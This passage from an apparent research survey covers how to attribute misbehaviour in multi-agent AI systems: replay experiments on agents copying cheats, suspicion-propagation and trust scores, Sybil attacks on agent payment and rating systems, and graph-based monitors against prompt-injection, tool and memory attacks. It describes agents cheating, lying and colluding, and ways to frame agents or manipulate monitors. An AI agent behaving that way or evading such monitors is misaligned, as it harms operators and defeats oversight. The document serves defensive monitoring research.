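√[ *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*K* + *p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*K* ]

Suppose an agent cheated after a neighbour sent it a cheat. The agent cheats in 62 of 100 replays with the message and 20 of 100 without it. The message therefore raises the chance of cheating by an estimated 42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to 54. Reducing the margin of error from 12 points to 3 would take nearly 1,700 replays of each kind, which could be very expensive if a run is millions of tokens long.

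The replays that keep the message are needed because the agent doesn't always cheat when it receives the message. It cheated in the original run but stayed honest in 38 of the 100 replays with the message. Comparing only the original run with the 20% cheating rate in replays without the message would put the effect at 80 points, but part of that difference comes from rerunning the agent, not from removing the message.

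Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a similar error in identifying which of an agent's own steps led to a failure. Rerunning the agent from an early step also redoes every later decision, so an irrelevant step can seem important. Shah addresses this by finding the latest step at which redoing the decision still has a statistically significant effect on the outcome.

Deleting a message also shortens the agent's history, which could affect its behaviour. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists alternatives, such as substituting harmless text of the same length or attributing the same words to another sender. Changing the sender could show whether an agent copied a cheat because of its content or because it came from a teammate. The paper cites an experiment in which models' rates of correcting identical wrong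 claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on whether the claims appeared to come from the model's own reasoning or from a user, tool or memory.

A saved state may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of an environment in which tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of an AI model. Replays from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An operator that only compared the replays with one another would have missed this problem. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, every replay matched the original run.

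Models can add randomness of their own. Shah notes that models on a provider's shared servers can give varying answers even at settings meant to prevent this. An operator comparing only rates doesn't need each replay to match the original exactly, but the replayed agent must misbehave about as often as the original agent would have in the same situation.

An agent's surroundings may affect its decisions as much as the messages it receives. In the invoice example, if the operator replays D's decision to pay without B's message that invoice 118 had passed its check, B's false entry is still in the spreadsheet, so the replay measures only the effect of the message. To measure the effect of everything B did, the operator has to start the replay before B made the entry and let the other agents react afresh. Each replay also has to simulate the payment, or D will pay the supplier again.

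Removing one message can also make its influence look too small when other messages would have had the same effect. In Vaid's experiments, luna agents cheated almost as often after one accepted cheat as after three, so removing two of the three would hardly have reduced cheating, while removing all three would have cut it by more than half.

Shah handles interacting causes with the Shapley value, which averages how much each cause adds over every possible order of adding them. Suppose two neighbours send the same cheat, and the agent cheats 62% of the time with either message or both, but only 20% of the time with neither. The message added first contributes 42 percentage points and the other contributes nothing, so each receives 21 points on average. The split is the same if the agent needs both messages to reach 62%, but only in this second case would blocking one neighbour prevent the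 extra cheating.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of messages, since ten messages can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. Shah therefore samples some of the possible orders. In an artificial test where two steps caused a failure only together, the method gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Shah's published tests use artificial cases with known causes, so they don't show how well the method works on real groups of agents.

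### How accurately investigators can attribute failures

Many investigators use a method that requires less work. They give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure and at what step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 220 failures from three systems and also recorded the instructions and messages each agent had received.

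| Test | Evidence | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full logs and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Even with full logs, the investigating model named the wrong agent in about a third of the failures. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs, accuracy in naming the step fell from 30% to 19%. Replay added little in this test, where the model used it only to check candidates it had already picked from the log. It raised accuracy in naming the agent by 0.8 points, or about two of the 220 failures.

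Newer methods improve on these results. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that first filtering the log for unusual activity raised accuracy by 11.2% for identifying the agent and 7.7% for identifying the step. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on a language model's internal activity as it reads the log. On two sets of failures from Zhang and colleagues' collection, the system's accuracy at identifying the step was 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. Today's models may also do better, since the tests in the table mostly used models from 2025 or earlier.

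The disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. Jin and colleagues look for the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the invoice example, that action is B inventing an order number. Chen and colleagues instead blame an agent that was supposed to catch the mistake and still could have. At 09:07, C told A to hold the invoice, and D did not pay until 09:10. Under their rule, the blame could fall on A, which had three minutes to stop the payment. Blaming A may help an engineer repair the system, but a monitor that used this rule to find the liar would flag the wrong agent.

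Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to any method that infers a cause only from the log, because an event that merely accompanied the failure can look like its cause. They would accept such a method if someone had tested it against causes confirmed by replay and reported how often it was wrong.

### Tracing a spread to its first agent

A replay can test whether one agent influenced another, but an investigator may also want to know where a spread began, which is often hard to tell from the graph alone. Suppose that cheating spreads along a chain until 101 neighbouring agents cheat, and that each new case is equally likely to appear at either end of the group. The best guess for the source is the middle agent, but this is correct only if exactly 50 of the 100 later cases appeared on each side, which has a probability of about 8%. With 10,001 cheating agents, the probability falls below 1%.

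Devavrat Shah and Tauhid Zaman studied this problem for rumours and found that branching makes the source easier to locate, but only up to a point. One example is a network without loops in which every agent has three neighbours and cheating is equally likely to cross any available link next. The best guess there is an agent from which no single branch contains more than half of the other cheaters. As the spread grows, the probability that this agent is the source approaches one in four, because in three out of four cases one of the source's branches grows to contain more than half of the other cheaters. If every agent is linked to every other, as when an analyst replaces a message board with direct edges, the graph doesn't help locate the source, and a guess among 700 cheaters would be right once in 700 times.

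Knowing when each agent first cheated helps much more. If cheating spread from a single agent and the log records these times exactly, the earliest cheater is the source. The times can also rule out particular links, provided the log records when an agent read its neighbour's message, not just when the neighbour sent it. If the recorded times are hours off, as some of the estimates for the Hugging Face attack may have been, the source may not appear to be the earliest cheater.

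Cheating may also have more than one source. In Vaid's networks, some agents began cheating without having seen the planted cheat. An investigator who traced all the cheating back to the earliest case would blame one agent for others' independent decisions.

Two agents may start cheating at nearly the same time without one having influenced the other. Aral and colleagues found that friends were between 100% and 500% more likely to adopt a mobile service within two days of each other than they would have been if adoption times were random. But similar people often adopt at similar times without influencing each other, and a comparison that ignored this overstated the role of influence in same-day adoption by about 200%. A faulty software update could likewise cause several agents to start cheating at about the same time.

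An investigator can use the timing of the cheating to narrow down the possible sources, then take the agents that cheated soon after a suspected source and replay them without its messages. If they cheat just as often, the investigator can next check what else they had in common, such as a broken task or a new tool.

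## Methods that pass suspicion from neighbour to neighbour

Replaying agents is slow, so a monitor watching thousands of them may need a quick score for each. Many detectors start from seeds, which are agents already judged guilty, and pass suspicion outward along the edges. Researchers first developed the main methods for other purposes, such as calculating probabilities, ranking web pages and tracing stolen money. Each method makes an assumption about links, and honest agents can score high where it is false.

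### Belief propagation

Suppose 5% of agents misbehave and each misbehaving neighbour is evidence of guilt with a likelihood ratio of 4. An agent's starting odds of guilt are 1 to 19, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by 4 for each such neighbour.

| Misbehaving neighbours | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two | 16 to 19 | 46% |
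| Three | 64 to 19 | 77% |

Belief propagation extends this calculation to a whole graph, including agents whose neighbours are only suspects. Each agent *i* sends each neighbour *j* a message, which is a likelihood ratio. Let *a* be the probability that *i* is guilty if *j* is guilty, and *b* the probability that *i* is guilty if *j* is innocent. Let *L* be the product of all the likelihood ratios that bear on *i*, from its own conduct and from every neighbour except *j*. The message from *i* to *j* is then

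*λ* = (*aL* + 1 − *a*) / (*bL* + 1 − *b*)

Each agent multiplies its starting odds by all the messages it receives, and the agents repeat the exchange until the messages stop changing.

In the example, *a* is 4/23 and *b* is 1/23, the only values that give a ratio of 4 and keep the overall rate of guilt at 5%. If *i* is certainly guilty, *L* is infinite and the message is 4. If nothing is known about *i*, both *L* and the message are 1, so *j*'s odds don't change. If *i* is merely the neighbour of a known culprit, *L* is 4 and the message is about 1.35, so *j*'s probability of guilt rises from 5% to 6.6%. With links this weak, an agent three steps from the culprit has a 5.2% probability of guilt, almost the same as the overall rate.

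The multiplication assumes that an agent's neighbours provide independent evidence, meaning that once we know whether the agent is guilty, one neighbour's conduct doesn't help us predict another's.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Neighbours that misbehaved for a shared reason, such as a faulty tool, do not provide independent evidence. The correct likelihood ratio for three neighbours is the ratio for the first, times the ratio for the second given the first, times the ratio for the third given the other two. If the tool always makes all three misbehave together, the last two ratios are 1, and the agent's probability of guilt stays at 17%. If those ratios are 1.2 and 1.1, the probability rises to 22%. The 77% figure comes from counting the same evidence three times. If a monitor flagged 100 agents with this score, the score would imply that 77 were guilty, but only about 17 would be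 if the neighbours always misbehave together.

Loops in the graph cause the same error even when there is only one piece of evidence. As *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains, leaving *j* out of the message to *j* stops evidence from going straight back to the agent it came from, but not from returning by a longer route.

Suppose that A, B and C are all linked to one another and always behave alike, so each passes on any likelihood ratio it receives unchanged. An alert about A has a ratio of 4, which puts the probability of misbehaviour at 17% for all three. A sends the 4 to B, B sends it to C, and C sends it back to A. Another copy goes the other way round. A then multiplies the original 4 by the two returning 4s and reaches 77%, although there has been only one alert. After another lap, A reaches 98%.

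Loops distort scores less when links are weak. If the three agents had the weaker links of the earlier example and A were also linked to a known culprit, the returning messages would raise A's score only from 17.4% to 17.6%. Double counting is therefore most serious in tightly connected teams whose members strongly resemble one another.

Belief propagation gives exact answers on graphs without loops if its probabilities are right. With loops, it may settle on a wrong answer or, as *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes, keep swinging between two answers. It has still worked well in some applications, including the decoding of error-correcting codes. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022) describes how to get exact answers by merging nodes until no loops remain. But a merged node must represent every combination of guilt and innocence among its members,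 and 20 agents have more than a million combinations. An approximation that takes less computation is to count all the neighbours that share a tool or a task as one neighbour.

### Random walks from a seed

Another family of methods imagines a walker that starts at a seed. At each step it follows a random edge with probability *α*, and otherwise jumps back to a seed. An agent's score is the share of time that the walker spends there. The update rule is

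**f** ← (1 − *α*)**u** + *α*W**f**

Here **f** lists the agents' scores, **u** divides a total weight of 1 among the seeds, and W splits each agent's score among its neighbours. According to *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data* (2020), such methods assume that nodes of the same class tend to link to each other. In a graph of agents, this means assuming that misbehaving agents interact mostly with each other.

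The table below applies this rule to the invoice example, with B as the seed, *α* set to 0.5 and an edge between B and C in place of the shared spreadsheet.

| Agent | Score | Score if C had not reported B |
|---|---|---|
| B, the culprit | 0.594 | 0.636 |
| A, which received the report | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| C, which made the report | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| D, which paid the invoice | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| E, which received the payment | 0.028 | 0.030 |

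C looks more suspicious because it reported B. The report added an edge between C and A, so the walker now sometimes moves between them instead of going straight back to B. C and A now both rank as more suspicious than D, even though D sent the money.

A monitor can use these scores to rank agents, but not as probabilities of guilt. The scores always add up to 1, so adding agents to the graph can lower everyone's score without making anyone less likely to be guilty. To estimate how likely an agent with a given score is to be guilty, the monitor needs the scores of agents it already knows to be guilty or innocent.

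### Trust scores against fake accounts

The walker can also start from trusted agents, and the monitor can then be cautious about accounts the walker rarely reaches. This is a common defence against Sybils, fake accounts that one person creates in bulk. The owner can link the fakes to one another without limit, but needs real participants to link to them. In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023), each participant runs its own walks, and trust decays with distance. A single global ranking such as PageRank does not reliably resist Sybils. Starting from trusted agents relies on those agents seldom linking to fakes. It also gives an honest newcomer the same low score as a fake, so a low score shows only that an account lacks endorsement.

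Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, apply the idea to x402, a protocol through which agents pay for web services request by request. They treat every payment as an endorsement by the payer. Service *i* has the score

*rᵢ* = *sᵢ* + *α* Σⱼ *wⱼᵢ rⱼ*

where *sᵢ* is any reputation it already has from elsewhere, *rⱼ* is the score of payer *j*, and *wⱼᵢ* is *j*'s share of the payments to *i*. Before computing the shares, Shi and Joo take the logarithm of 1 plus each payment's value in dollars and give older payments less weight. If 10,000 new wallets with no reputation pay a service, they add nothing to its score.

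However, the shares add up to 1, so a service's score depends on the average reputation of its payers, and a rival can lower that average. Shi and Joo's example of an honest service has 50 reputable payers and $5,000 in payments. If each paid $100, a rival could halve those payers' contribution to the score by sending the service 333 payments of $1 from new wallets. Shi and Joo report no experiments on attacks.

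*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the payments that a particular buyer has made. A new provider gains reputation with that buyer only if other customers of the buyer's existing providers also pay the new provider. This makes some edges expensive to fake. An attacker loses only the network fee when it pays its own accounts, but it loses the full amount when it pays someone else's service, and it cannot create a payment from an honest buyer however much it spends.

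Ramji and colleagues tested their ratings on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days in 2026. For 23.6% of buyers, the provider that one version ranked first was the one the buyer chose next, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. To manipulate that version, an attacker had to spend 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a rule that counts shared customers. But the average buyer in the data spent only about $37, so 20% is about $7.50.

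*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives each link a limit instead of a score. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, however much trust those accounts extend to one another. This caps the loss without deciding which accounts are guilty, and the limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

### Taint rules for payments

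Taint tracing follows money instead of estimating guilt. Suppose a wallet receives 1 stolen unit and 99 clean ones. Investigators have used three rules for what it pays out:

| Rule | Update | Result for the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | Everything is tainted if any input was | All 100 are fully tainted |
| Haircut | Each unit takes the average taint of the inputs, weighted by value | Each is 1% tainted |
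| First in, first out | Each unit paid out takes the taint of the earliest unit not yet spent | One is fully tainted and 99 are clean |

Under poison, the total taint grows. If the wallet pays one unit to each of 100 others holding 99 clean units apiece, 10,000 units are now tainted. Haircut keeps the total at 1 unit but spreads it ever more thinly. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) reports that, under both rules, a couple of large bitcoin thefts from 2014 had left some taint in more than 90% of active wallets by 2017. By then, knowing whether a wallet had any taint was almost useless for finding a thief.

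The first-in, first-out rule keeps the taint concentrated. It comes from Clayton's case, an 1816 English decision in which a court had to match deposits in a failed bank to later withdrawals. *Making Bitcoin Legal* proposes the same rule for stolen bitcoin. The order of the payments then determines who receives the tainted unit, and that recipient may know nothing about the theft.

All three rules assume that taint passes to whoever receives the money, whether or not the recipient knew of it or agreed to the payment. This may be reasonable when a victim tries to recover property, because an innocent person can hold stolen money. But it fails as a measure of the recipient's guilt whenever someone can send money without the recipient's consent.

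### The transfers from Tornado Cash

This happened on a large scale in August 2022. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), sanctioned it and a list of its addresses on 8 August. Someone then used it to send well-known wallets 0.1 ether each. The security firm PeckShield had counted more than 600 recipients by 13 August, according to BlockTempo's *Over 600 addresses received 0.1 ETH from Tornado Cash*. The recipients included Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon.

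A wallet's owner cannot refuse an ordinary transfer of ether, but the lending service Aave blocked some recipients from its website, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, according to ForkLog's *Aave blocks Justin Sun’s wallet amid Tornado Cash sanctions*. The block resembled the poison rule because receiving a tiny amount was enough to trigger it. Under the haircut rule, receiving about 0.1 tainted ether would have made a wallet that already held 100 clean ether about 0.1% tainted.

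Aave soon began lifting the blocks. Anthony Sassano, an Ethereum commentator, complained publicly and then regained access without contacting the company. A recipient with no audience might have found it harder to get the mistake noticed.

OFAC did not clarify the legal position until September 2022, when it said that its rules technically applied to these unsolicited transfers from strangers. Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions* explains that recipients had to report the transfers and might need a licence to use the funds, but that OFAC would not prioritise enforcement against late reports if there was no other link to sanctions.

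In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers by blocking the central Tornado Cash programs, which were not property because nobody could own or alter them. *OFAC FAQ 1078*, an annotated copy of the guidance on unsolicited transfers, predicted that OFAC would amend or withdraw the guidance as a result. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling was about what counts as property, so it did not settle whether an unwanted payment should count against its recipient.

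*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that habit and legal uncertainty still discouraged some participants from dealing with Tornado Cash after addresses were removed from the sanctions list.

### Edges an agent chose and edges imposed on it

An agent chooses an edge if the edge exists because of something the agent did, such as sending a message, making a payment or opening a file. An edge is imposed on an agent if someone else created it. Many edges are chosen at one end and imposed at the other. For example, the sender of the 0.1 ether chose 600 edges, and each recipient had one imposed on it.

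Imposed edges let an attacker frame an honest agent. Suppose a monitor uses the likelihood ratio of 4 for every misbehaving neighbour and counts any message as an edge. An attacker with three accounts already known to be malicious can raise any agent's score from 5% to 77% by sending it one message from each. The monitor also double counts the evidence, because one person controls all three accounts.

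A monitor can prevent this by considering who could have faked the edge. When computing suspicion, it should give weight to edges the suspect chose, because a stranger cannot create those. For trust, it should give weight to edges the trusted party chose, because the agent being assessed cannot create those. A payment from a known culprit to an agent is therefore weak evidence against the agent, and a payment from an unknown agent to a reputable service is weak evidence in the unknown agent's favour.

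An agent can still choose an edge without choosing to misbehave. Among the invoice agents, this rule would clear D, which only received B's lie. It would not clear A, which gave B its work, or C, which opened the spreadsheet to check it. Similarly, many of the agents that chose to use the message board took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Ignoring imposed edges altogether would also miss some culprits, because an accomplice may receive instructions in a message it never asked for and then carry them out. A monitor can treat such a message as a reason to check what the agent did next, since the agent chooses whether to reply, run an attached file or pass on the instructions. Payments can be harder to interpret. For example, an Ethereum wallet has a single balance of ether, so its owner's next payment does not show whether the owner accepted the unwanted 0.1 ether.

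### What agent payment and reputation systems record

Systems built for agents in 2025 and 2026 differ in whose choice their records show. An x402 payment carries the buyer's signature, so it shows that someone with the buyer's key chose the seller. It does not show that the seller chose the buyer, because the seller publishes a price that anyone can pay. The signature also does not show whether the agent chose the seller itself or followed its operator's instructions.

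*ERC-8004*, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, no longer requires an agent to consent to being rated. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. A later draft required a signed authorisation. One commenter in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argued for dropping this requirement because it discouraged feedback without stopping fake accounts. The version in use since January 2026 lets anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators rate the agent, even if they have never dealt with it.

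In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 150,000 of these ratings on three blockchains. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The standard sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme value can control an agent's mean. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero. On the cheapest blockchain, a rating typically cost $0.0027 to submit. The rated agent can publish a reply but cannot delete the rating.

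| Record | Who creates it | Part played by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| x402 payment | The buyer, by signing | The seller offers a price to anyone |
| ERC-8004 rating, 2025 drafts | The client | The rated agent authorises the client |
| ERC-8004 rating, in use | Anyone but the agent's owner or operators | None needed |
| AgentValve trust link | Mainly the agent that extends trust, through payments and feedback | Receiving a payment creates no trust towards the payer |
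| ERC-8107 endorsement or refusal | The agent or person judging | None needed |

*ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a registry of trust between agents. It separates withdrawing one's own endorsement from refusing to rely on an agent at all, so an agent can stop vouching for another without accusing it. But a project's gatekeeper that refuses to rely on one agent also shuts out any agent whose only chain of endorsements runs through the refused agent. Endorsements belong to a name, so whoever takes over the name inherits the trust given to its previous holder.

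Even researchers who expose fake reputations may have to rely on association. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source, and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers on the three blockchains as possible participants in coordinated campaigns. They excluded funding by smart contracts, but customers who withdraw from the same exchange can still share a first funder. The first funding can also be an imposed edge, since anyone can send money to a new wallet. A flagged group is more suspicious when its reviewers also gave many agents the same scores and reused the same labels, as Xiong and colleagues found in the largest groups, because this is evidence of what the reviewers themselves did.

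Some agents may soon leave fewer public edges. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) notes that each ERC-8004 rating permanently publishes the client's address, the agent, the score and labels for the task, which lets competitors work out whom a company deals with. It proposes cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show that it meets a condition, such as a minimum audit score, without revealing its identity or past dealings. A monitor could then check the condition, but would have far fewer edges along which to pass suspicion.

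## Graph anomaly detectors for AI agents, and why unusual is not the same as guilty

A method that passes suspicion along edges needs seeds or trusted agents to start from. An operator without either may still have many logs from days when, as far as anyone knows, nothing went wrong. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal behaviour from these logs, then scores each agent by how far it departs from that model. Since 2025, several research groups have built detectors for AI agents that combine this idea with the interaction graph.

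### Rare behaviour and misbehaviour

An anomaly is a departure from a model of normal behaviour, whether or not it breaks a rule. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 agents prepares the annual audit. Once a year it opens every invoice and sends a large file to an outside accountant. No other agent does this, so a detector trained on ordinary days would probably give it a high anomaly score, even though it is doing its job.

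Misconduct can also look ordinary. For example, five sales agents that are supposed to compete for a customer's orders could secretly take turns winning. Each would win one order in five, at a price within the usual range, as it might in honest competition. The customer would overpay, but no single agent would stand out.

The likelihood ratio is a behaviour's frequency among guilty agents divided by its frequency among innocent ones. A detector trained only on innocent agents can estimate the second frequency but not the first. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 innocent agents sends a large file outside the company in a given week, but only 1 in 10,000 guilty agents does, because thieves prefer to leak data in small pieces. Sending a large file is very unusual, but its likelihood ratio is 0.1, so it is evidence of innocence. Winning one order in five is equally common among colluding and honest sellers,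 so its ratio is 1.

In a small experiment in *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between individual agents and the whole system. They attacked one of six cooperating agents through a tool and compared that run with one without the attack. Each agent's state, a numerical summary of its activity, differed by at most 3%, while the state of the whole system differed by almost 52%.

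The agents in a harmful run may even be following their instructions. He and colleagues tested an email assistant in which one agent sorts incoming messages and another replies, with permission to forward a message if necessary. An attacker's email asked the recipient to forward it to a third person, and the replying agent did so, passing on the malicious link in the email. This run followed the same path through the graph as harmless ones, so He and colleagues had to use the content to tell them apart.

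### How a graph neural network scores an agent

Most of the detectors described here use a graph neural network, which combines what an agent wrote with what its neighbours wrote. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns each agent's message into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. For each agent, the network averages the embeddings of its neighbours.
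3. It multiplies the agent's own embedding and the neighbours' average by weights learned in training, and adds the results to get a new embedding for the agent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3. After the second pass, an agent's embedding also reflects the messages of its neighbours' neighbours.
5. A final calculation turns each embedding into a score.

Steps 2 and 3 can be written as

*hᵢ* = *f*(*W₁xᵢ* + *W₂x̄ᵢ*)

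where *xᵢ* is the agent's embedding, *x̄ᵢ* is its neighbours' average, *W₁* and *W₂* are the learned weights, and *f* is a simple function that often just replaces negative numbers with zero. Designs differ in the details, for instance in whether they weight all neighbours equally.

The averaging can hide what an agent itself did. Suppose five agents are all linked to one another, and each embedding is replaced with a single number, 1 if the agent's message contains a cheat and 0 if not. Four of the agents cheat. If both weights are 0.5, the honest agent moves from 0 to 0.5 after one pass, because all its neighbours are at 1, and each cheater moves from 1 to 0.875. After a second pass, the honest agent is at 0.69 and the cheaters are at 0.83, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.14.

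Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with this by adding each agent's original embedding back after the averaging. Their detector, XG-Guard, therefore keeps some evidence of an agent's own conduct, however many neighbours the agent has.

### Six detectors

G-Safeguard (2025) was an early detector of this kind, and later researchers usually compare their work with it. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang) and *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describe two more. SentinelAgent, built by He and colleagues, also uses a graph but relies on a language model's judgement instead of a graph neural network.

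| Detector | Input | Training signal | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Messages and graph | Agents labelled as attackers or innocent | Resemblance to the labelled attackers | Isolates the agent |
| GUARDIAN | Messages and graph over several rounds | The discussion so far | Error in rebuilding the agent's message and links | Removes the highest-scoring agent each round |
| XG-Guard | Whole messages, parts of words and graph | Discussions without attacks | Distance from the discussion's average | Cuts the links of the three highest-scoring agents |
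| SAIGuard | Agents' roles, memory, tools and history, the new message and the graph | Runs without attacks | Error in rebuilding the message's predicted effects | Blocks the message or has it rewritten |
| SentinelAgent | Messages, tool calls and paths through the graph | None of its own; uses written policies and known attack paths | A language model's judgement, plus any match with an attack path | Alerts staff and can intervene |
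| INFA-Guard | Messages and graph over several rounds | Agents labelled as attackers, infected or innocent | Separate probabilities of being an attacker and of being infected | Replaces attackers and rewrites infected agents' replies |

Only G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learn from labelled examples of misbehaviour, so only they can learn both terms of the likelihood ratio. But Pan and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard relies on people to label the examples and may miss kinds of attack that the labels leave out.

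GUARDIAN compresses the messages and links into fewer numbers, then rebuilds the originals from them. Common patterns in the discussion are easier to rebuild, so a large error marks an agent as unusual. Zhou, Wang and Yang train the model further after each round, leaving out the agents it has already removed. This lets it adapt to the topic, but if most of the agents are corrupt from the start, it learns their behaviour as the common pattern.

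XG-Guard's training contains no attacks either. Pan and colleagues train it to match each agent with the average of its own discussion and to reject the average of a different one. They use a message that belongs elsewhere as a stand-in for a malicious one. The training therefore rewards detecting that an agent is off topic, which the audit agent might well be. XG-Guard also shows which parts of a message raised the score. In one example it highlighted the words "should be accepted as accurate", but it sometimes highlights punctuation marks.

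SAIGuard scores a message before the recipient acts on it. A graph neural network estimates how the message would change the recipient and the agents connected to it, and a second network reconstructs the result. The detector intervenes if the reconstruction error is roughly three standard deviations above its usual level. When someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender rewrite it. This works even when no agent is guilty, and a mistaken intervention discards one message rather than removing an agent.

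SentinelAgent starts with a list of normal paths through the graph and a list of paths an attacker could use. It doesn't treat every path outside the normal list as a possible attack, on the grounds that this would cause too many false positives. Instead, a language model proposed specific attack paths, and security experts corrected them. When a run matches one of these paths, the match only triggers another check of the agents on it, with a lower threshold for suspicion. If the system still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

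INFA-Guard treats attackers, which someone has turned against the group, differently from infected agents, which the attackers have misled. In the invoice example, B would be the attacker and D, which believed B's lie, would be infected. Zhou, Lu and colleagues found that when they dealt only with the attackers, the rate of successful attacks after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks on memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools than when they dealt with the infected agents too.

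INFA-Guard's remedy for infected agents is mild, but wrongly flagging an agent as an attacker is harmful. The system replaces a supposed attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be one, including that agent's role, memory and tools. If the flag is wrong and the agents have different jobs, the group could lose the only agent that specializes in a particular job.

### What the tests measured

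Researchers test most of these detectors on groups of agents that discuss a question or use a tool over several rounds. Shi and colleagues describe a common arrangement of eight agents and three attackers. The agents form a chain, a tree, a star with one central agent, or a random graph.

There are three main types of attack. In prompt injection, an attacking agent has instructions to mislead the others, for example by arguing for a wrong answer. In a tool attack, the attacker tries to get agents to misuse a tool, for example to steal private data. In a memory attack, someone plants false records in the agents' memory or in the sources they consult.

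The usual measure of detection is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent agent. Guessing gives 50%. Pan and colleagues ran several detectors on the same tests, including two that other researchers had built for any kind of graph. DOMINANT looks for nodes that are hard to rebuild, and TAM looks for nodes that are unlike their neighbours. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the four graph shapes.

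| Attack and question set | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | TAM | DOMINANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 98.2–100% | 87.1–91.1% | 44.4–56.4% | 44.0–46.7% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 98.2–99.6% | 92.0–95.1% | 45.8–62.2% | 54.7–59.6% |
| Prompt injection, arithmetic | 97.8–99.1% | 97.3–98.7% | 48.4–71.1% | 66.6–69.0% |
| Tool attack | 97.8–100% | 98.7–99.6% | 52.0–70.7% | 86.2–89.8% |
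| Memory attack, retrieved documents | 97.8–100% | 98.7–99.6% | 50.2–66.2% | 64.4–66.7% |
| Memory attack, common sense | 95.1–96.0% | 90.7–96.0% | 51.1–59.6% | 27.1–32.9% |

XG-Guard scores nearly as well as G-Safeguard without using any labelled attacks, although it scores below 90% in two of the 24 tests. TAM is often little better than guessing, so in these groups, an agent's difference from its neighbours was a poor sign of guilt.

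DOMINANT's last result is worse than guessing. It gave the innocent agent the higher score in about 70% of comparisons with an attacker, so the unusual agents here were mostly innocent. With no defence against this attack, 21% to 28% of agents misbehaved or answered incorrectly. When DOMINANT chose which agents to isolate, that rose to between 41% and 49%, probably because it cut off agents with correct answers and left the attackers connected.

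Pan and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, and an AUC does not give one because the rate depends on the monitor's threshold. They always label the three highest-scoring agents as attackers, which suits a test with exactly three attackers. Each missed attacker then means that one innocent agent is flagged. With eight agents, a recall of 90% would therefore imply a false-positive rate of 6% (an average of 0.3 of the 5 innocent agents). In a group of eight with no attackers, the same rule would still flag three agents, a false-positive rate of 37.5%.

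Information about false positives is scarce for the other detectors too:

| Detector | Agents in the tests | Attackers | New graphs, sizes or models | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, as Pan and colleagues ran it | 8 | 3 | Four graph shapes | No rate given |
| GUARDIAN | Usually 4, also 3 to 7 | Usually 1 | Full and sparse graphs; four models | 8% to 31% of removals were wrong |
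| XG-Guard | 8 | 3 | Four graph shapes; three models | No rate given |
| SAIGuard | 8, also 20, 50 and 80 | 3 in the main tests | Four graph shapes; four models | 1.6% of flagged messages were harmless in one test |
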